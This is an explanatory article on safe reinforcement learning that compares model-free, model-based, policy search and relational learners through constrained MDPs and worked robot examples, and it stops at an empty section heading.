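# Safe reinforcement learning by class of learner: model-free, model-based, policy search and relational methods

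## Reinforcement learning, safety constraints and the four classes of learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the numerical rewards that follow. Nobody tells the agent which action is right, so it makes mistakes as it learns. These mistakes are harmless in a simulator, but a robot arm moving at random near factory workers can injure someone. Safe reinforcement learning covers methods that limit such harm during learning, afterwards, or both. García and Fernández (2015) wrote *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* to give the field a taxonomy, which it lacked. One column of a table in the survey sorts algorithms by the type of learner they use: model-free, model-based, policy search or relational.

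### Markov decision processes

The standard description of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each time step the agent observes the current state and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. The transition probabilities give the likelihood of each new state, and they depend only on the previous state and the action. This condition, the Markov property, means that the description of the state must include everything from the past that still matters.

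Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. If the robot searches on a high battery, the charge stays high with probability α and otherwise drops to low. If it searches on a low battery, the charge stays low with probability β; otherwise the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot and recharge it. Each can earns a reward of 1, and each rescue a reward of −3.

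A policy is the rule, often random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the task), r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Because chance affects every step, one policy yields different returns in different episodes, and most algorithms look for the policy with the highest expected return. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Given the action values of the best policy, an agent can act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in each state.

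A reinforcement learning agent has to explore at first, taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A common method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action that currently looks best. Such methods do not account for danger. García and Fernández point out that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad, and that it cannot recover from some states, such as a helicopter crash. They conclude that in high-risk environments an agent cannot avoid every bad state without some knowledge from outside its own experience.

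Putting harm into the reward, as the −3 does, does not ensure that the agent will avoid it. Suppose that waiting brings no cans, that a search leaves the battery level unchanged nine times in ten (α = β = 0.9), and that γ is also 0.9. A robot on a low battery then has a higher expected return from searching than from recharging if a successful search brings more than about 1.9 cans on average. Above that threshold, the robot with the highest expected return strands itself repeatedly, because a rescue carries a penalty of only three cans and restores a full battery.

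### A budget for harm, and a price

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) takes harm out of the reward and gives it a signal of its own. At each step the environment emits a cost as well as a reward, often simply 1 when something unsafe happens and 0 when nothing does, and the designer sets a budget d. If R(π) is the expected return of policy π and C(π) its expected sum of costs, the problem becomes:

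maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

When there are several kinds of harm, each can have its own cost and budget. Some formulations discount costs in the same way as rewards, while others add them up over an episode without discounting. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, used undiscounted costs when it proposed constrained problems as the standard for research on safe exploration.

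Ray and colleagues criticised the alternative, a fixed penalty inside the reward, for two reasons. First, a designer cannot compute the right penalty from the safety requirement before training. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may produce an agent that learns nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually yields a safe policy does not ensure safe behaviour during training.

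The usual way to solve a CMDP keeps the penalty but adjusts its size during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated environments for this research, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine, and the car may learn to drive recklessly if trips pay well enough. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

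That fine is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. It turns the constrained problem into one with a single objective:

find the policy that maximises, and the λ ≥ 0 that minimises, R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

For any given λ, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each unit of cost subtracts λ from the return. Training alternates between updating the policy to increase this penalised return and changing λ in proportion to C(π) − d, so that λ rises while C(π) exceeds d and falls, though never below zero, while C(π) is below d.

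In the can-collecting robot example, suppose that a successful search brings four cans on average and that each rescue counts as 1 towards the constraint, with a penalty of λ. When λ is zero, the robot always searches, and its expected discounted number of rescues from a full battery is 0.32. Once λ exceeds about 3.3, in addition to the three cans already deducted for each rescue, recharging on a low battery gives a higher return and the rescues stop. If the limit is 0.1, always searching exceeds it, while recharging whenever the battery is low gives up cans that the robot could have collected within the limit. At the value of λ where the two policies are equally good, the robot can meet the limit exactly by choosing at random between searching and recharging when its battery is low. A constrained problem may therefore need a random policy even when the unconstrained problem does not.

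The Lagrange multiplier λ adjusts in response to the policy's behaviour, and it can adjust late. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why. For a fixed policy with mean cost c and cost limit d, the multiplier contributes λ(d − c) to the objective. This term is linear in λ, so its exact minimiser is zero while c is below d and jumps to the largest permitted value once c exceeds d, which means the penalty starts only after the policy violates the constraint.

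The formalism also doesn't help anyone decide what should count as a cost. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that a badly written cost function makes an agent unsafe just as a badly written reward function does, so constraints merely move the problem. They reply that people can learn cost functions from human data, just as they can learn reward functions, and conjecture that a rule such as not striking a human will transfer between tasks better than a reward will. The first claim is plainly right, but they ran no experiment to test the second.

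Researchers used constraints before this, though rarely in this form. García and Fernández give four rows to the "constrained criterion", with constraints on the expected return, on its variance, and on actions that cannot be undone, and others set by the legal and business rules of a tax-collection system in New York State. They objected that thresholds are hard to choose and that such constraints do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. The separate cost signal with a budget has since become the common form. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) opens its formal treatment with it, and the safety chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers CMDPs before any algorithm.

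### When the limit applies, and to what

The condition C(π) ≤ d does not specify which policies must satisfy it. Training produces a long series of policies, and the condition may apply only to the last one or to all of them.

Much of the field tests the safety of the final policy. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare algorithms by the final policy's return and cost. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark, also averages the final policy's cost over 128 evaluation episodes and counts the policy as safe if the average is below 25. An agent could violate the safety constraint many times during training and still pass. This is acceptable if all the training happens in a simulator, but the test doesn't show whether an agent can train safely on real robots.

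To measure safety throughout training, Ray and colleagues proposed the cost rate, the sum of all costs since the start of training divided by the number of steps taken. Multiplying it by the average episode length gives the average cost of a training episode, which can be compared with d. They acknowledged that a long run can average out very high costs early in training, and that a run whose costs vary widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

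The two measures can give quite different pictures of one algorithm. Over the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues' version of a standard policy-gradient method with a Lagrange multiplier, TRPO-Lagrangian, finished training with a budget overrun of 1.8% of that of PPO, an unconstrained method. Its cost rate over the whole of training was 26.5% of PPO's. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because the overrun counts only cost above the budget while the cost rate counts all of it. The rest is harm done before the policy had settled. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace violations during training to the multiplier itself, which oscillates and overshoots. Damping those swings was still a research topic six years later, in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian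 Methods* (2026). (How constrained training works in detail is a matter for policy search.)

Apart from when the budget applies, it also matters whether it limits the average cost per episode or the cost of every episode. C(π) is an expectation, so a budget on it limits only the average. A policy that has zero cost in nine of every ten episodes and a cost of 100 in the tenth meets a budget of 10 exactly.

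*Saute RL* (2022) shows how far apart the two can be. For one task, in which a simulated car drives to a goal, the paper reports the mean cost per episode during training and the 90% and 99% quantiles, the levels that one episode in ten and one in a hundred exceed.

| Method | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 | 2.96 |
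| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 | 2.91 |
| PID-Lagrangian (Stooke and colleagues) | 13.72 | 48 | 83 | 2.91 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 2.81 |

The PID-Lagrangian method has a lower mean safety cost than the unconstrained agent, but its worst 1% of episodes are worse. Sauté, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state the agent observes, brings both quantiles to zero with a small loss in score. Its mean cost of 0.22 must therefore come from fewer than one episode in a hundred, and those episodes must average about 22 or more. These results come from one team's runs on one task, and the comparison includes the team's own method, but the gap between mean and tail in the other rows does not depend on which method did best.

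Wachi, Shen and Sui describe requirements stricter than a limit on average cost in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. One is that the total cost of an episode must stay within the limit with probability 1. A stricter one is that the cost of every step must do so. Limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state fall between these and a limit on the average. Limiting the average number of unsafe visits can also limit this probability, because the probability of at least one visit is never larger than the expected number of visits. A budget of 0.01 expected visits per episode therefore keeps the probability of any unsafe visit to at most 1%, but a budget of 25 doesn't restrict it, since a probability can't exceed 1.

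When a safety limit applies and how strict it is are independent in principle, but in the literature stricter limits tend to come with guarantees that cover training. Wachi and colleagues record whether each algorithm has a proof of safety during training, after convergence, or neither. Of the 18 algorithms in their table that learn by interaction under a limit on expected total cost, 12 have no safety guarantee, five have one only after convergence, and one has both. Of the eight under a fixed limit on every step, seven have both. Sauté falls between these groups, with a limit on every episode but a guarantee only after convergence. This pattern fits what García and Fernández said about outside knowledge. A guarantee for the first episode cannot be based on experience, so the designer has to supply something else, such as a known safe starting region or an assumption about how quickly the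 danger can change. An algorithm with that knowledge can often check each step.

### The "Allowed Learner" column

García and Fernández's survey divides algorithms mainly by whether they change the optimisation criterion or the exploration, rather than by class of learner. Those in the first group replace or restrict the expected return, using worst-case, risk-sensitive or constrained criteria. The second group keeps the criterion and includes methods that use outside knowledge (initial knowledge, demonstrations or a teacher's advice) and methods that guide exploration by a measure of risk. García and Fernández acknowledge that the division is not strict, since a new criterion also changes how the agent explores.

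The learner appears later, in their discussion, as one of four columns in a table of 30 algorithms. The other three columns give the size of the state and action spaces, the form of risk and the exploration strategy. Their definitions of the four classes are short:

- Model-free methods, such as Q-learning, learn by backing up the rewards they have experienced, so that a state or action takes on value from what followed it.
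- Model-based methods try to estimate the true model of the environment by interacting with it.
- Policy search methods modify a policy directly, by search or another optimisation technique, to increase the expected long-term reward.
- Relational methods use a different representation of states and actions, a relational or first-order language, which describes a scene by its objects and the relations between them.

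The survey uses "model-free" only for methods that learn values. Today the term usually covers any method that learns no model of the environment, including most policy search, so "value learning" is a less confusing name for the survey's class.

The rows of the table divide very unevenly.

| Class | Rows | Changes the criterion | Changes the exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free (value learning) | 21 | 9 | 12 |
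| Model-based | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Policy search | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Relational | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Some placements are open to dispute, but moving a row or two would not change the overall pattern. In 2015 most work on safe reinforcement learning used value learning, including almost all the work that changed the criterion. The two smallest classes, policy search and relational methods, have too few entries to generalise from. Both policy search rows cover methods that evolve neural networks from a starting population that already contains competent controllers, and the relational row is a single paper from 2004.

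García and Fernández connect the class of learner with the kind of safety it can offer in two passing remarks. First, the choice of risk measure can restrict the choice of algorithm. For example, an agent that may only enter states it can return from needs a model, known or learned, to identify those states. Second, criteria that penalise variability by passing the return through an exponential function are not easily used with Q-learning and related algorithms, although the survey names Borkar's work of 2001 and 2002 as a notable exception. If such remarks hold generally, the class of learner limits which safety requirements an algorithm can handle.

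### How the classes looked in 2015

The survey also passes judgement on the four classes, and those judgements now belong to the history of the field.

García and Fernández wrote that most people used value learning, generally with ε-greedy exploration or a similar rule, and that the randomness in such rules left some chance of the learner getting into a dangerous situation.

They wrote that few model-based methods could handle large or continuous problems, and that most scaled badly as the number of variables grew. Learning an accurate model could require exhaustive exploration, and aggressive exploration could itself end in catastrophe. So the model-based agent, like the value learner, still needed a way to collect data safely. The only solution they cite is Abbeel's (2008), which learns the model from a teacher's demonstrations. Their table is slightly more favorable to model-based methods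 than their text. Three of its six model-based rows deal with large state and action spaces, compared with four of 21 for value learning, though two of those three are the methods that learn from demonstrations.

But they also credited model-based methods with lower sample complexity, meaning that these methods need less experience, and above all with foresight. An agent with a model can predict what an action will do before taking it, and can practise on experience that the model generates. They therefore called building models an open issue and key to progress in safe reinforcement learning.

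García and Fernández rated policy search as good at avoiding risky situations, but noted that any safety it had during learning came from the teachers placed in the initial population. Martín H. and Lope had won the helicopter task of a 2009 competition this way, by seeding evolution with networks that copied error-free controllers. But it is hard to tell from a network's weights which situations it knows, and García and Fernández thought this made it "almost impossible" to build in safe exploration during learning. They mentioned only briefly that relational methods could also work in risky domains, usually by starting from supplied examples.

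The verdict on policy search is the most outdated. It was based on two evolutionary systems, but the methods that later became dominant use gradients to adjust a network while measuring its cost. Such methods make up much of Wachi and colleagues' list for the expected-cost problem, and they include the constrained baselines PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS in *CRAX*. Few of them are proven to be safe during training, so the old reservation still partly holds.

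## What each class of learner estimates and what it optimises

Given the same experience, a model-free agent may learn how much each action is worth, a model-based agent how the environment responds, a policy search agent which way to adjust its policy, and a relational agent a rule about a kind of object. What the agent learns affects how much harm it does before it can act safely. An invented example, small enough to solve by hand, makes the four classes easy to compare.

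A delivery robot can cross a tiled platform by two routes. The short route gives a return of 10 if the robot doesn't fall, but it crosses a wet tile at the platform's edge, where the robot falls with probability 0.1. A fall ends the delivery with a return of 0 and a cost of 1. The long route always gives a return of 8 and carries no risk. The cost budget is 0.05 per delivery, and there is no discounting (γ = 1).

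The short route has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a robot without a budget would always take it, at an expected cost of 0.1. If the robot takes it with probability p, the expected return is 8 + p and the expected cost is 0.1p. The budget limits p to 0.5, so the best permitted policy takes the short route half the time, for a return of 8.5. The two routes tie when 9 − 0.1λ = 8, so the Lagrange multiplier λ is 10. These calculations depend on the fall rate, which the robot doesn't know at the start.

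### Value learning: what each action is worth

A value learner takes in transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Q-learning, the best-known method of this class, keeps a table of action values and changes one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and a newer one that combines the reward just received with the best value available from the next state.

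Suppose that α is 0.5, that all values start at zero, and that the short route has two steps, walking to the wet tile (reward 0) and crossing it. The first successful delivery raises the value of crossing to 5 and leaves the value of walking to the tile at 0. The second raises the value of walking to the tile to 2.5, because that step now leads to an action worth 5, and raises the value of crossing to 7.5. Over repeated deliveries, the reward for crossing therefore comes to influence the choice of route.

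To get a policy from the table, the robot picks the action with the highest value. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes Q-learning as off-policy, meaning it can learn the values of the best policy from data that another policy produced, such as a human demonstrator or a conventional controller. The robot could therefore learn from records of other robots' crossings, although any falls in those records would have happened to the other robots.

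With enough data and a small learning rate, the table shows about 9 for the short route and 8 for the long one. The robot can't tell from the 9 that the short route is dangerous, because a route that yielded 9 every time would have the same value. To respect the budget, the robot needs a second table, called a cost critic. It updates this table using costs instead of rewards, and the value of the action it will actually take instead of the maximum value. The cost critic's entry for crossing approaches 0.1.

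Even with both tables, picking the highest value doesn't produce the best permitted policy. In the can-collecting example, only a random policy uses the budget exactly, and the tables don't determine how often to take each route when the two tie at λ = 10. Someone has to add a rule for mixing the routes, such as dividing the budget of 0.05 by the estimated fall rate.

The robot has to fall to make that estimate. The usual formula for the number of tries needed to estimate a rate q to within a margin w, with 95% confidence, is 1.96² × q(1 − q) / w². For a rate of 0.1 and a margin of 0.03, it gives about 384 crossings, which would include about 38 falls. Even then, the estimate is rough. If it comes out at 0.07, the robot takes the short route 71% of the time and its true expected cost is 0.071, well over the budget. If it comes out at 0.13, the robot takes the short route 38% of the time and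 gives up some return unnecessarily.

Crossing less often doesn't reduce the number of falls. A robot that took the short route on half its deliveries would stay within the budget on average, but it would still fall about 38 times in the 384 crossings, which would take 768 deliveries. Rarer accidents don't reduce the number of falls either, because estimating a rate of 0.001 with the same relative precision takes about 42,600 crossings and about 43 falls. García and Fernández note that methods that learn the probability of an error state by temporal differences must visit it repeatedly.

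Small samples can mislead the robot in either direction. About 35% of robots would make ten crossings without a fall, and a cost critic that started at zero would still be at zero. Conversely, with a learning rate of 0.1, two falls in a row lower the value of the short route from 9 to 7.29. A robot that always picks the route with the highest value would then switch to the long route permanently and never correct the error. Q-learning therefore needs exploration. Its convergence guarantee, as Gammelli and colleagues state it, requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, which for the robot includes crossing the wet tile.

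### Model-based learning: what happens next

A model-based learner can use the same transitions, but it records the next state itself and not only what that state is worth. The simplest model is a table of counts. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the estimate as

T(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and n(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that led to s′. The policy then comes from planning. Value iteration, a standard planning method, repeats the following update for every state until the values stop changing:

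V(s) ← max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and the sum runs over all possible next states. With the correct fall rate, a planner can calculate the short route's value as 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 without any further crossings. The same model gives the route's expected cost as 0.1, and the planner can use these numbers and the budget to calculate that p should be 0.5.

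Moerland and colleagues define a model as reversible access to the environment's dynamics. A planner using the model can return to the same state and try a different action, while a real robot has to continue from wherever its last action left it. A fall inside the model harms nobody, but the robot still has to collect data for the model, which it can do safely in this example.

Suppose there are other wet tiles in the middle of the platform, where a slip only makes the robot skid. The robot crosses them 384 times, skids about 38 times, and estimates a slip rate of 0.1 without falling. If the slip rate at the edge is the same, and the designer tells the robot that a slip there means a fall, it can plan the best permitted policy before it goes near the edge. Q-learning would get nothing useful from those 384 crossings, because a skid changes neither the payment nor the cost and so doesn't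 affect the values it estimates.

A plain table of counts could not do this either, because it has a separate entry for every state and action. The entry for the edge tile is still zero divided by zero after any number of crossings in the middle of the platform. The robot avoids the falls only because someone assumed that all wet tiles share one slip rate. The model makes that assumption useful, but data from the middle of the platform can't confirm it.

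If the slip rate at the edge is really 0.2, perhaps because the tile slopes, the robot still takes the short route half the time, so its expected cost is 0.1, twice the budget. It also gains nothing from the risk, because the short route's true expected return is then 0.8 × 10 = 8, the same as the long route's. The margin of 0.03 doesn't account for this error, which comes from a tile that the robot never crossed, because it covers only chance variation among the tiles that it did.

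In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) writes that planning as if an estimated model were true solves "the wrong problem", although it may work well when the model is close to the truth. His example is a data centre with three heat sources whose temperatures grow by about 1% per step without cooling. If a tiny error puts the estimated growth factor for one source just below 1 instead of just above it, the planner predicts that this source will cool down by itself and so cools it less. García and Fernández warn that such errors can be fatal in physical systems, and that typical model-based algorithms ignore the uncertainty in their estimates.

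### Policy search: which way to change the policy

Policy search leaves out both tables and adjusts the policy's parameters directly. The robot's policy needs only one parameter, θ, with the probability of taking the short route given by p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). A policy gradient method estimates how the expected return J changes with θ, and moves θ a small step in the direction that increases it. The gradient is

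∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) Σ ∇ log π(a | s)]

where τ is one episode, R(τ) is its return, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and the sum runs over the steps of the episode. Transition probabilities do not appear in this formula. Gammelli and colleagues show why. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms in that sum do not depend on θ, so they vanish when one differentiates. REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods of this kind, runs the policy, averages the bracketed expression over the episodes, and takes a step.

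At p = 0.5, the derivative of log π is 0.5 for the short route and −0.5 for the long one. A successful short delivery contributes 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the gradient estimate, a fall contributes 0, and a long delivery contributes −0.5 × 8 = −4. Weighted by probability, these average 0.45 × 5 + 0.05 × 0 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.25. The average is positive, so the robot should take the short route more often, which is correct as long as nothing penalises falls.

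But the individual contributions vary widely around that average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. For the average to be two standard errors above zero, the robot needs about 1,230 deliveries, including about 61 falls. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average return of 8.5, from every return. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged and reduces the standard deviation to about 1.06, so 72 deliveries, including about four falls, are enough. In Recht's extreme example, subtracting a million from every reward wouldn't change which policy is best, but it would make the plain algorithm a million times slower.

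Four falls is far fewer than 38, but the deliveries that produce them only show which direction increases the return. To check a policy against the budget, the robot also has to measure the policy's average cost. At p = 0.5, estimating the cost of 0.05 to within 0.015 takes about 811 deliveries, during which the robot falls about 41 times.

The plain method uses only two totals from each delivery, the return and the cost. If a 40-step delivery ends in a fall, the method assigns the same return of 0 to all 40 actions, although only the last one took the robot onto the wet tile. Harmless skids in the middle of the platform do not change the totals, so the robot learns as little from them as the value learner did. The robot has to take the short route to estimate the gradient. The true gradient is p(1 − p) when falls carry no penalty, and it shrinks towards zero as p does. At p = 0.01, only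 one delivery in a hundred provides any evidence about the wet tile, and a robot that has stopped crossing gets none.

Basic policy gradient methods also can't reuse older deliveries, because they are on-policy, meaning that each update needs data from the current policy. Gammelli and colleagues give this as one reason the methods need so much data. The same holds for much simpler forms of policy search, which try out altered policies and keep the changes that help. Suppose the robot compares p = 0.4 with p = 0.6, which have expected returns of 8.4 and 8.6. It must make about 950 deliveries with each, and fall about 95 times in all, before that difference is two standard errors above zero.

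Direct policy search has a clear advantage in this example because its policy can be random. When falls are penalised with weight λ, the gradient becomes p(1 − p)(1 − 0.1λ). At λ = 10 it is zero for every p, so the penalised return alone doesn't single out p = 0.5. The changes in λ single it out, because λ increases whenever p is above 0.5 and decreases whenever p is below it. The simplest updates circle around p = 0.5 and λ = 10 without settling there, which is a small case of the oscillation that Stooke and colleagues set out to damp.

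### Relational learning: what holds for every wet tile

A relational learner can attach any of the estimates above to its description of objects and relations. Its data are facts, for example that tile 7 is wet, that tile 7 is at the edge, and that the robot is on tile 7. From many such facts it can learn a rule with a variable:

wet(X) ∧ steps_onto(robot, X) → slips(robot), with probability 0.1

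The symbol ∧ means "and", and X stands for any tile. The learner estimates the probability by dividing the number of slips by the number of steps onto wet tiles, wherever they occurred. Under a second rule, a robot that slips on an edge tile falls, which links slipping to the cost. With both rules and a map, the robot can plan as a model-based learner does.

A relational learner can also estimate values by fitting a regression that predicts the Q-learning target, the reward plus the best next value, from the relational description. The one relational method in García and Fernández's table, by Driessens and Džeroski, starts such a regression from demonstrations that a human teacher recorded. The learner then uses the resulting partial Q-function to explore, and is more likely to choose actions with higher estimated values.

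The robot then moves to a new building, where the rewards are the same but the short route crosses two wet edge tiles. A table indexed by tile number has no entries for the new tiles, but the rule applies to them immediately. It gives the short route a fall probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and an expected return of 8.1. Within the budget, the robot can take that route about 26% of the time, for an expected return of about 8.03.

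An error in the rule carries over to this building. If the true slip rate on edge tiles is 0.2 here too, the short route leads to a fall with probability 0.36 and has an expected return of only 6.4. The robot's expected cost is then about 0.095, nearly twice the budget, and its expected return is about 7.58. It would do better by always taking the long route. The wrong rate also made the robot take risks without any gain in the first building.

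One fix is to add the condition edge(X), which gives edge tiles their own rule. The 384 harmless crossings then no longer count as evidence about the edge, and the robot has to fall to learn the new rate. A narrower rule is less likely to mix cases that differ, but it is based on less safe data. The learner also can't write the correct rule if the slope matters and the language has no term for it.

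### Data, computation and reuse

Recht compares the classes by how much each learns from a time step. A model has to predict every state variable, so each step gives it one equation per variable to fit, or 12 for a robot with 12 state variables. Value learning gets one equation per step, which links the value of the current state and action to the reward and the next value. Policy search uses the rewards only to score whole trials. Model-based learning also performed better in Recht's own tests on linear systems.

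Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion, because a policy is often simpler than the environment. The delivery robot's policy needs only one number, while a model of the building may include many details that never affect the choice of route. Recht reports this argument and adds that "model-free" methods still make modelling assumptions, since choosing the form of a Q-function is one. The number of equations per step is also a poor measure of safety. The 384 crossings in the middle of the platform and the 384 at the edge are equally large samples, but the numbers of falls differ by about 38.

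The methods rank differently by computation. A Q-learning step changes one entry and compares a few values, whereas value iteration repeatedly goes through every state, action and possible next state. If the state has ten variables with ten possible values each, there are ten billion states. In large problems designers therefore replace the tables with functions such as neural networks, which can generalise to states that the agent has never visited but may be wrong about them. Continuous actions also make value learning harder, because finding the highest-valued action becomes a separate optimisation problem. A policy gradient method avoids that search by drawing actions from a distribution whose parameters it adjusts. Relational rules require extra computation for matching, since a rule with two variables has 10,000 possible matches among 100 objects.

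The classes also differ in what they can keep when the task changes. Suppose the payment for the short route drops from 10 to 8.5. Its expected return is now 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65, so the robot should stop using it. A model-based robot that learns of the new payment can work this out immediately. The value learner's table contains only a 9, with no record that this came from a payment of 10 and a fall rate of 0.1, so the robot has to keep crossing until the value drops below 8. A policy search robot must also keep crossing until its gradient estimates turn negative, and both robots risk further falls in the meantime.

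If the budget drops to 0.025 instead, the value learner's cost critic still gives a fall rate of 0.1, so the same division as before gives p = 0.25 without new deliveries. The model-based robot reaches the same answer by planning. A policy search robot that has kept only θ has no stored estimate of the fall rate, so it has to adjust p through new deliveries, and its expected cost exceeds the new budget until p reaches 0.25.

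## Worst-case, risk-sensitive and cost-aware value learning

A value learner chooses actions by comparing numerical estimates, so it can be cautious only if those estimates reflect risk. The value of 9 that Q-learning assigns to the delivery robot's short route does not show the risk of a fall. Researchers in the 1990s changed the calculation to give bad outcomes more weight. Later work kept the expected return and added a separate estimate of danger. Today's neural-network safety critics follow that design.

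### Values that assume the worst

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the expected return with the worst possible return. García and Fernández reproduce his example of two policies with expected returns of 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ. A learner that maximises the expected return picks the first, but that policy's return can be as low as 44 + 2γ. The second policy's return is never below 310 + 2γ, so choosing it lowers the expected return by 1 and raises the worst-case return by 266.

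Heger's algorithm, Q̂-learning, changes the update rule of Q-learning to

Q̂(s, a) ← min[Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

The algorithm keeps the smaller of the two terms in the bracket, the old value and the new target. It uses no learning rate and does no averaging. Values can only decrease, so the table has to start with values at least as high as the best possible return.

Suppose the delivery robot treats each route as a single action and both routes start with a value of 20. The first successful crossing lowers the short route's value to 10, and the first long delivery lowers the long route's value to 8. The first fall lowers the short route's value to 0, and later successes cannot raise it. The robot needs ten crossings on average, including one fall, to reach this value, whereas estimating the fall rate took about 38 falls. It needs so little data because it only has to find out whether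 a fall is possible.

For the same reason, it treats a fall rate of one in ten the same as one in a million. Either way, the value drops to 0 at the first fall. If the long route could also end in a fall, however rarely, its value would eventually be 0 too, and the robot would have no reason to prefer it.

Gaskett (2003) found this problem in a cliff world, a grid where the agent can fall off an edge by chance. When the agent always took the highest-valued action, he found Q̂-learning so pessimistic that, in García and Fernández's summary, it could do more harm than good. The agent learned to jump off the cliff from its starting square. This can happen if, for example, each step has a penalty of 1, a fall has a penalty of 100, and every route risks a fall. Worst-case values ignore the chance of reaching the goal, so jumping at once, with a penalty of 100, ranks above walking three steps and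 possibly falling, with a worst-case penalty of 103.

Two softer versions followed. Heger's α-value ignores returns so low that they occur with probability less than α. For the short route, with its fall rate of 0.1, an α of 0.05 still gives a value of 0, but an α of 0.2 gives 10, as if the robot never fell. Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning blends two targets:

r + γ[(1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′)]

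Setting β to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. At β = 0.5, Gaskett found about the same pessimism as with Q̂-learning, although the agent did sometimes reach the goal. The formula suggests that this pessimism arises because the minimum is taken over the agent's own next actions, not over chance outcomes. Beside a cliff, one of those actions is to step off, so at β = 0.5 the learner values each square on the edge as though it would step off half the time.

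### Weighting bad surprises more heavily

In *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998) sought a compromise between optimizing for the average case and the worst case. Their algorithm modifies Q-learning by scaling the temporal-difference error, which is positive when a step turns out better than expected and negative when it turns out worse. Before each update, it multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, where κ is between −1 and 1. Setting κ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and as κ approaches 1 the learned policy approaches the best worst-case policy. Negative values of κ make the agent seek risk.

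The values settle where the weighted surprises cancel out. For the short route, that means

0.9 × (1 − κ) × (10 − Q) = 0.1 × (1 + κ) × Q

With κ = 0 the solution is 9. With κ = 0.5 it is 7.5, below the long route's 8, so the robot changes routes. It switches at a κ of about 0.38. An ordinary learner would also value the short route at 7.5 if the robot fell on 25% of crossings instead of 10%. A later paper, *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, applies a general utility function to the temporal-difference error and reports the same effect, in which the function transforms the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. With suitable utility functions, its agents behave like people in some ways, treating risk differently for gains and for losses.

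Neuneier and Mihatsch proved that their algorithm converges with probability 1 when the values are stored in a table, but it slows down as κ approaches 1 or −1. Their bound guarantees that each round of updates removes at least a certain share of the remaining error. This share is proportional to 1 − |κ|, so it is ten times smaller at κ = 0.9 than at κ = 0. A larger step size can partly offset the slowdown.

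Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the method on an artificial stock whose price, between 1 and 2, tended to rise but became more likely to collapse as it got higher. At each time step the agent held its capital in the stock or in cash, and it paid transaction costs when it moved into the stock. Training used 2,000 generated prices. As κ rose from 0 to 0.9, the agent bought in fewer situations, and at 0.9 it bought in only five. The worst-case learner never bought, because the price could always fall. They then simulated 10,000 runs from a state in which a collapse was likely, with policies trained at κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The cautious policies had fewer losses and about the same gains. This is an advantage over penalising variance, which also discourages unusually good results.

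κ doesn't set a limit on harm, because the fall rate it permits depends on the payment. At κ = 0.5 and a payment of 10, the delivery robot accepts the short route if its fall rate is below about 7.7%. If the payment doubles to 20, it accepts a fall rate of up to about 33%. A designer who wants a fall rate of at most 5% can't choose κ without knowing the payments, and has to choose it again when they change. García and Fernández object to all methods that distort action values, partly because the true long-term values are lost. The 7.5 is neither the short route's expected return nor its fall rate, and the table doesn't contain enough information to recover either.

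### A separate estimate of the chance of failure

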